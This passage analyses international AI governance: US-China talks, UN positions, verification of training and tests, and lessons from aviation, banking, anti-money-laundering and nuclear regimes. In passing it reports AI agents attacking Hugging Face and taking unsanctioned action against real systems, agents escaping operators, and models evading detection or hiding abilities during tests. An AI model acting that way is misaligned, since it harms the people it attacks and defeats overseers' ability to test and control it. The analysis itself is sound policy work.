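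An agreement between the United States and China not to race on AI requires both countries to fear the risk. If China thought the risk negligible, it would race, and the United States would then do better to race too. An honest disagreement about the science can therefore prevent an agreement as easily as bad faith can.

### Positions at the UN Security Council

Company heads and governments took positions on testing and restraint at a Security Council meeting that France convened on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, and common standards for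 testing models for misuse and loss of control.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

Governments were divided on global AI standards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against exclusive blocs that force others to take sides.

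Speeches don't commit anyone to act, and the companies stood to gain from a common standard, which would bind their competitors and might replace several national ones. Still, the speeches suggest where agreement is possible. Kratsios objected to a pause and to new institutions, but a shared test format requires neither, and the United States helped found the network that compares test methods. Fu's objection to blocs would not apply to a standard open to every country. An agreement to slow down, by contrast, had no American support.

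### Rivalry and the US-Chinese talks

Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", which is close to saying that the race will be decided once. Companies also feel pressure to compete. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown that month, he warned that Chinese developers might eventually pull ahead. Analysts told ABC News that the US and China both had an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but the analysts disagreed about how likely one was and expected little substantial cooperation soon.

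The two governments have nevertheless kept talking. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who think such talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing good reason to reveal little.

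China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of wider trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. This difference in names hardly matters, but the channel will not work well if the two governments mean different things by "incident".

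Before the American and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether they did. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

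Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump vowed to block strong regulation and that his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

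Bessent also reported a more specific result, an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires automatically might break the first rule but not the second. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

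Rivalry between the United States and China has not ruled out agreements that serve both sides. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. Even with a channel for such alerts, each government will be tempted to wait until the other has noticed, because an alert admits a failure and may expose a vulnerability.

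### Sovereignty

Kratsios wrote after the September summit that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A future administration might be more willing to agree to global standards, but a treaty would still need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hopes Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a global pact easier. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with Congress but expected it to take time.

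Governments could agree on a common test and each enforce it under their own laws, so no foreign official would have power over an American or Chinese company. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. A board with similarly limited powers could help countries agree on a test format, but it could do little about a country that promised to slow AI development and then sped it up.

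The sovereignty argument is also weaker when harm crosses borders. A government that refuses all outside scrutiny of its developers is asking other countries to accept risks they have no say over.

### Verifying training and tests

Training a frontier model usually takes very large data centres, and satellites can spot their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But satellite images do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

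In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on large AI training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check that the recorded training produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large undeclared stock. The scheme would need the cooperation of chipmakers in rival countries, and it would miss untracked chips already in use.

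Safety tests are also difficult to verify. Inspectors can confirm that the released model is the one that was tested by comparing digital fingerprints, since any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. But they cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the developer trained the model to hide an ability. A model may also behave differently during a test, and Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that some systems had already tried to evade detection.

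Governments have security reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. Anyone who thoroughly tests a model that finds vulnerabilities learns what the model can attack. The test itself can also go wrong. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

Verification does not have to be perfect, however. In the prisoner's dilemma above, raising the chance of detection from one in four to one in two cuts the necessary penalty from 4 points to 2. When both sides fear the same disaster, inspections need only make each side confident enough that the other is holding back. Data on chip sales and electricity use, along with reports from whistleblowers, could add to what inspectors find. Imposing penalties may be harder than verification, because a country that cuts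 off trade with a cheat also hurts its own exporters.

### Differing aims

Governments want AI standards for different purposes. The EU's AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, while the American review of frontier models focuses on national security. Schwab and colleagues observe that many governments without a frontier developer are more concerned about access to computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese test for harmful answers may penalise political speech that European law protects.

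These aims overlap on a few dangers. No government wants a chatbot to teach terrorists to make a pathogen, or AI agents to escape from their operators. Standards could start with these dangers. Countries could sometimes agree on how to measure a problem without agreeing on how much of it to accept.

A standard limited to catastrophic dangers would leave discrimination and surveillance to national law, so it would do little to protect people whose governments practise both.

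### Unequal expertise and representation

Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI convention. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American and that none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was finished. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI developers in the twenty jurisdictions the study covers, so lack of interest does not explain these absences well.

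The importance of a country's participation depends on the agreement's purpose. Only countries with frontier developers can slow a frontier release, so a pact between the United States and China would achieve most of what a worldwide one could. Broad participation matters more for a test format. If its designers come from a few rich countries, they may overlook languages, scams or medical uses that are common elsewhere, and other governments will have less reason to adopt it.

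Countries need experts to take part in negotiations on AI standards, even when they are entitled to join. A ministry with three AI specialists cannot follow the UN, the G20 and several standards committees at once. Countries could share experts through regional bodies, and richer governments could pay for them, although experts paid by a foreign government may hesitate to oppose it.

### Competing forums

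The large number of forums is hardest on small delegations, but large delegations add to it. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says Brussels is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. China has founded its own organisation for AI cooperation, while the United States prefers direct talks with China. Each tends to favour forums where it has influence.

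According to Faveri and colleagues, this creates a dilemma for rule-makers. Copying an existing rule keeps things simple but entrenches its faults, while writing a better one adds to the confusion.

The lack of a common standard complicates incident reporting. A developer whose agents escape might have to consider European law, Californian law, the alert system that the Paris Declaration calls for and the new US-Chinese channel, each of which has its own reporting threshold or has not yet set one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Those totals don't show how many incidents would count as serious under each of the other systems. At the Security Council, Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report it.

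Having several forums also lets work continue in one when a government blocks another. The network of testing institutes kept running joint exercises after Britain and the United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement. Schwab and colleagues cite a more pessimistic argument from Chatham House, a British research institute, that governments will not coordinate effectively until an AI crisis has crossed borders, and will then have to build on existing institutions. The attack on Hugging Face may have been a mild version of such a crisis. The Paris Declaration and the US-Chinese channel followed within four months, but neither set binding limits on AI.

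### Openly downloadable models

Fu used the Security Council meeting to promote open-source models, which China's developers publish in large numbers. Publishing these models wins the developers users abroad and makes other countries less dependent on American companies. Delangue, whose company hosts such models, also argued for open-source tools, saying they keep a few companies or countries from controlling AI. Bessent, by contrast, says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models.

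A single developer outside an agreement not to publish dangerous AI models can be enough to defeat it, because no regulator can recall the copies after publication. If ten developers could each publish a model that makes cyberattacks much easier, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be only about 35 per cent.

However, open models make shared testing easier, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat a test. This is one reason the international network has used open models in its joint exercises. A standard could require tests before publication, and hosting sites could refuse to list a model without the results. A determined publisher could still use another site, so this rule would mostly delay dangerous releases. Even a few months' delay would give software companies time to fix flaws that a vulnerability-finding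 model had already revealed.

### Mutual recognition

Countries can reduce duplicate work without writing common rules through mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's tests or certificates as meeting its own rules. The AI Act already allows testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to become eligible to check high-risk AI systems for the European market. This provision does not cover the separate duties for frontier models.

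Experience with other products suggests that whether countries accept each other's safety checks depends on how much their regulators trust each other. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to do this in six sectors. The agreement worked for telecommunications equipment but never fully took effect for medical devices. The United States did not accept inspections of medicine factories by every EU country until 2019.

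Recognising other countries' safety reviews is even harder for frontier AI. The AI Office could hardly accept an American review as proof of safety while the threshold for that review is classified. The network also found that different testers' scores for the same model can differ by nine points. Developers would also have a reason to choose the country with the most lenient testers. A more cautious arrangement would recognise only the measurements. The AI Office could accept a British test result, recheck a sample and decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable.

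### Narrow agreements on a single danger

Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons has a good chance of wide support because governments would give up little by agreeing to it. Most have already renounced such weapons under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. This resembles the game in game theory in which both sides fear the same disaster.

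The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A similar ban for AI would need to specify what developers must do, such as testing whether a model gives useful help with pathogens and blocking that help if it does. Without those details, a government could support the ban and leave its developers' safeguards unchanged.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws, such as the lack of a duty to report incidents, before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

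### The reach of EU rules outside Europe

A company may follow EU rules everywhere because running a separate European version would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Bradford argues that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to make in separate versions for different markets.

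The argument over AI is mainly about the last condition. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's 2026 case against the effect. Companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to keep systems with weaker protections for other customers. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) goes further and argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice all apply to the model, so adapting it for each market would cost too much and the Code would become a global baseline for companies that sign it.

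Both arguments are partly right, because only some of the duties have effects outside Europe. A developer that tests a vulnerability-finding model for the AI Office can use the results anywhere, and securing the model's weights against theft protects customers worldwide. But the developer can limit incident reports to EU authorities, and could switch on a filter only for European accounts if the AI Office accepted this.

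Companies can also stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. A developer is less likely to leave Europe altogether, because it would lose revenue, but it can delay releasing its newest model there by months.

Political support for the spread of EU technology rules abroad may be weakening too. Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that these rules once spread partly because few politicians were paying attention. The White House now pays close attention to AI, and enforcement against American developers could bring retaliation.

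There is some evidence that the EU's rules are having an effect outside Europe. American developers published fuller safety frameworks, which anyone in the world can read, as the EU's deadlines approached. But California's deadline fell in the same period, so the EU's rules may not fully explain the change. If the AI Office ordered a developer to add a safeguard, researchers could get clearer evidence by checking whether users outside Europe also received it.

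## How other fields got international standards followed

Governments have changed their laws and practices to meet international rules on aviation safety, bank capital, money laundering and nuclear material, even though no world authority can fine them for ignoring those rules. In each field, an international body or a group of other states checks what a country does, and a powerful government or many private firms can make it expensive for that country to fall short.

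### Aviation safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states, founded under a 1944 convention. It adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation, and national regulators apply them. A state that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. States have an incentive to meet the minimum standards, because other members must then accept their pilots' licences and their aircraft's safety certificates.

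ICAO began compulsory audits of its member states in 1999. Its auditors check whether a country's regulator has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise airlines. They do not inspect every airline, and ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its aircraft. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, calls the monitoring extensive but notes that enforcement quality varies by country, partly because poorer countries have less money for it.

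The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) penalizes countries whose regulators fall short of ICAO standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the FAA started its own assessments of foreign regulators. It rates countries rather than individual airlines, so a well-run airline suffers if its government supervises badly. Airlines from a country that fails can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights as their own.

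The FAA downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014 and restored it in April 2015, after India hired more safety inspectors. It downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after Mexico amended its aviation law. The FAA has much less influence over a country whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States.

### Bank capital

Central bankers from the Group of Ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, months after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. In its 1988 accord, the committee asked international banks to hold capital, money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets weighted by risk. Company loans counted in full and home mortgages at half, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for the same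 amount in mortgages.

The accord was not a treaty, and the committee has no power over any bank. Much of the early pressure came from the United States and Britain, which announced a joint capital standard in 1987 and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. This gave Japan and others good reason to negotiate a common rule. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the accord, including many with no seat on the committee, because investors and rating agencies took it as a sign of a sound banking system.

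The Basel rules failed before 2008 because a bank could comply and still be fragile. Banks favoured assets with low risk weights and moved others into separate companies that needed little capital. A revised accord in 2004 let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. Britain's regulator allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to do this in June 2007. The bank's capital requirement fell, and in July it announced a higher dividend. In September, Northern Rock could no longer get the short-term funding it relied on, a risk the Basel rules did not cover, and depositors queued to withdraw their money.

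The committee has since raised the requirements, added rules on funding and introduced published peer reviews. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but European banks continued to operate around the world. Measurement also remains a problem. When the committee asked banks in several countries to assess the same hypothetical loans in 2013, their answers differed enough to move a capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two points. AI testing institutes have similarly got different scores from the same model.

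### Money laundering

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from hiding money in the banking system. Its recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. It added rules on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials from other countries examine each member's laws and results, then publish a report.

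FATF may put a country with serious failings on its "grey list", which means the country has agreed to fix them under closer monitoring. It puts the worst cases on its "black list" and asks governments to apply extra checks or sanctions to them. Much of the burden on listed countries comes from private banks. Banks risk large fines, especially from American authorities, if they handle criminal money, so they check customers from listed countries more closely, delay their payments or turn them away.

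Two studies examined the financial effect of grey-listing. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries for the International Monetary Fund and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Matthew Collin and colleagues (2016) used records from the SWIFT payment network and found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. Neither study can fully separate the effect of listing from that of other bad news about the same country, such as a banking scandal.

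Listing also changes laws. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. It is much less clear whether this reduces laundering. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman (2014) posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules on checking customers' identity better than firms in rich countries. American firms were among the worst. The pressure seems to have worked on small states but had little effect in the United States, the country best able to apply it.

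### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, check seals and cameras, and compare the results with the state's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

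If the agency's board finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The council may impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

States accepted inspection in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power, a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology strengthened the arrangement by agreeing on conditions for their sales, including IAEA inspection.

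For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear material that states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency then wrote a protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but it applies only to states that accept it. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's declared plutonium did not match their samples, but the threat of penalties did not stop the country from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and it does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections.

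The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 led to a separate agreement on accidents. Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced anything, and within five months states adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. After the Hugging Face attack, the American and Chinese governments agreed about as quickly to create their channel for AI incidents, but they did not define what counts as an incident.

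| Field | Who detects a breach | Who imposes the cost | Why states accepted it | Shock that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO auditors; the FAA | The FAA, by limiting flights | Access to foreign airports and markets | The 1990 crash on Long Island |
| Banking | National supervisors; peer reviewers | Host governments; investors | Access to New York and London; reputation | Herstatt's failure in 1974; the 2008 crisis |
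| Money laundering | Officials from other countries | Banks that avoid listed countries | Access to international payments | The attacks of September 2001 |
| Nuclear material | IAEA inspectors | Security Council; exporters | Civilian technology; assurance about neighbours | India's 1974 test; Iraq's secret programme |

### Whether the same methods would work for AI

Nuclear inspection depends on counting material such as plutonium, and the closest equivalent in AI is computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that draws on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Governments would track advanced chips from factory to user, license large buyers, and have limits built into the hardware to stop chips from completing training runs above a set size. A computing limit is attractive because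 officials can apply it before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms will make any fixed limit obsolete. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall like this. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a new model matches older ones with less computation. This would help with new training runs but not with theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to train anything, and the original stays in place.

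Regulators can withhold market access from an AI developer that sells its model as an online service, just as the FAA can from an airline. The EU already has this power. But withholding access also hurts customers. After American export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada warned about dependence on a few powerful models and compared it to the links between banks in 2008, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. A government whose hospitals rely on a model will hesitate to ban it. Regulators may also be unable to withhold access to a model that anyone can download.

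AI also changes faster than anything the four regimes control. The Basel Committee took sixteen years to replace its first accord, while leading AI developers replace their models within months. Schiff suggests that governments may therefore have less to learn from precedent, but adds that they reacted fairly quickly to generative AI by amending the EU's draft law and founding safety institutes.

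ICAO's method copes with change better than a fixed limit does, because its audits examine the regulator. An international body could similarly check whether each country's AI regulator has enough experts, access to models before release and the legal power to stop a model. These checks would still make sense after several new generations of models. Britain would do badly on some of them today. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identifies gaps including statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a model.

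There are so few leading AI developers that a dozen inspection teams could cover them all, whereas the FAA has to consider every country whose airlines fly to America. But most of these developers are in the United States and China, and the older regimes have worked mainly when strong states put pressure on weaker ones. India, for example, needed American airports more than the United States needed Indian airlines. No country has that kind of advantage over both of the leading AI powers, and the EU's experience with its Basel grade suggests that a large economy can put up with a bad review.

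### Proposals modelled on financial self-regulation

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also published plans. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

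Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. Gadinis argues that companies already have internal safety systems, which outsiders could check. An independent body might apply its rules more evenly than the White House, whose threshold for reviewing models is classified.

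Graham Steele objects in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026) that self-regulation can be only a part of AI oversight, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. FINRA's example supports his objection, because its power depends on government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, a government agency supervises FINRA, and a broker it expels generally has to leave the business. An AI body with the same structure would lack that power if developers could leave whenever they liked.

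An American body would also have to persuade other countries to trust its results. Schiff finds that proposals for scientific panels have gained more support than proposals for international inspectors. Schiff also expects AI governance in the near term to resemble climate policy, where countries share goals but each decides how to pursue them. Most countries have missed their climate targets.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

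Canada's proposal goes further than a scientific panel. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, wants an international Technology Stability Board that would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He raised it with G7 and G20 counterparts in September. A few days earlier, Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, had said that a similar body for technology would make sense.

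The G20 founded the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, watches for risks and reviews whether members carry out agreed reforms. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 it was collecting information from members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model to share with regulators and central banks. It did not test the model itself. Canada's board, unlike its namesake, would test models, which is closer to examining each bank's new product before customers can buy it.

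The proposal has some support. According to Uuk, the three policy organisations behind November's open letter to EU leaders asked the EU to back it. Solomon told reporters on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

The countries that matter most have not agreed to it. Carney met Xi Jinping on 17 November, and Canada's account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation on AI governance but no coordinating body or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The White House rejects global governance of AI altogether. The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, had American backing from the start and was created after a crisis that had hurt nearly all its members at once.

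Even with American and Chinese support, the board would need someone to act on its findings. Central banks and financial regulators already had power over banks when they joined the Financial Stability Board. If the new board judged a vulnerability-finding model unsafe, the EU could use the AI Act to keep it off the European market, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not block it. The board could publish its assessments, as FATF publishes its lists, so that business customers and insurers could avoid developers that did badly. But banks act on FATF's lists because they fear fines for ignoring the risks, and companies that buy access to an AI model seldom face a comparable penalty for choosing an unsafe one.
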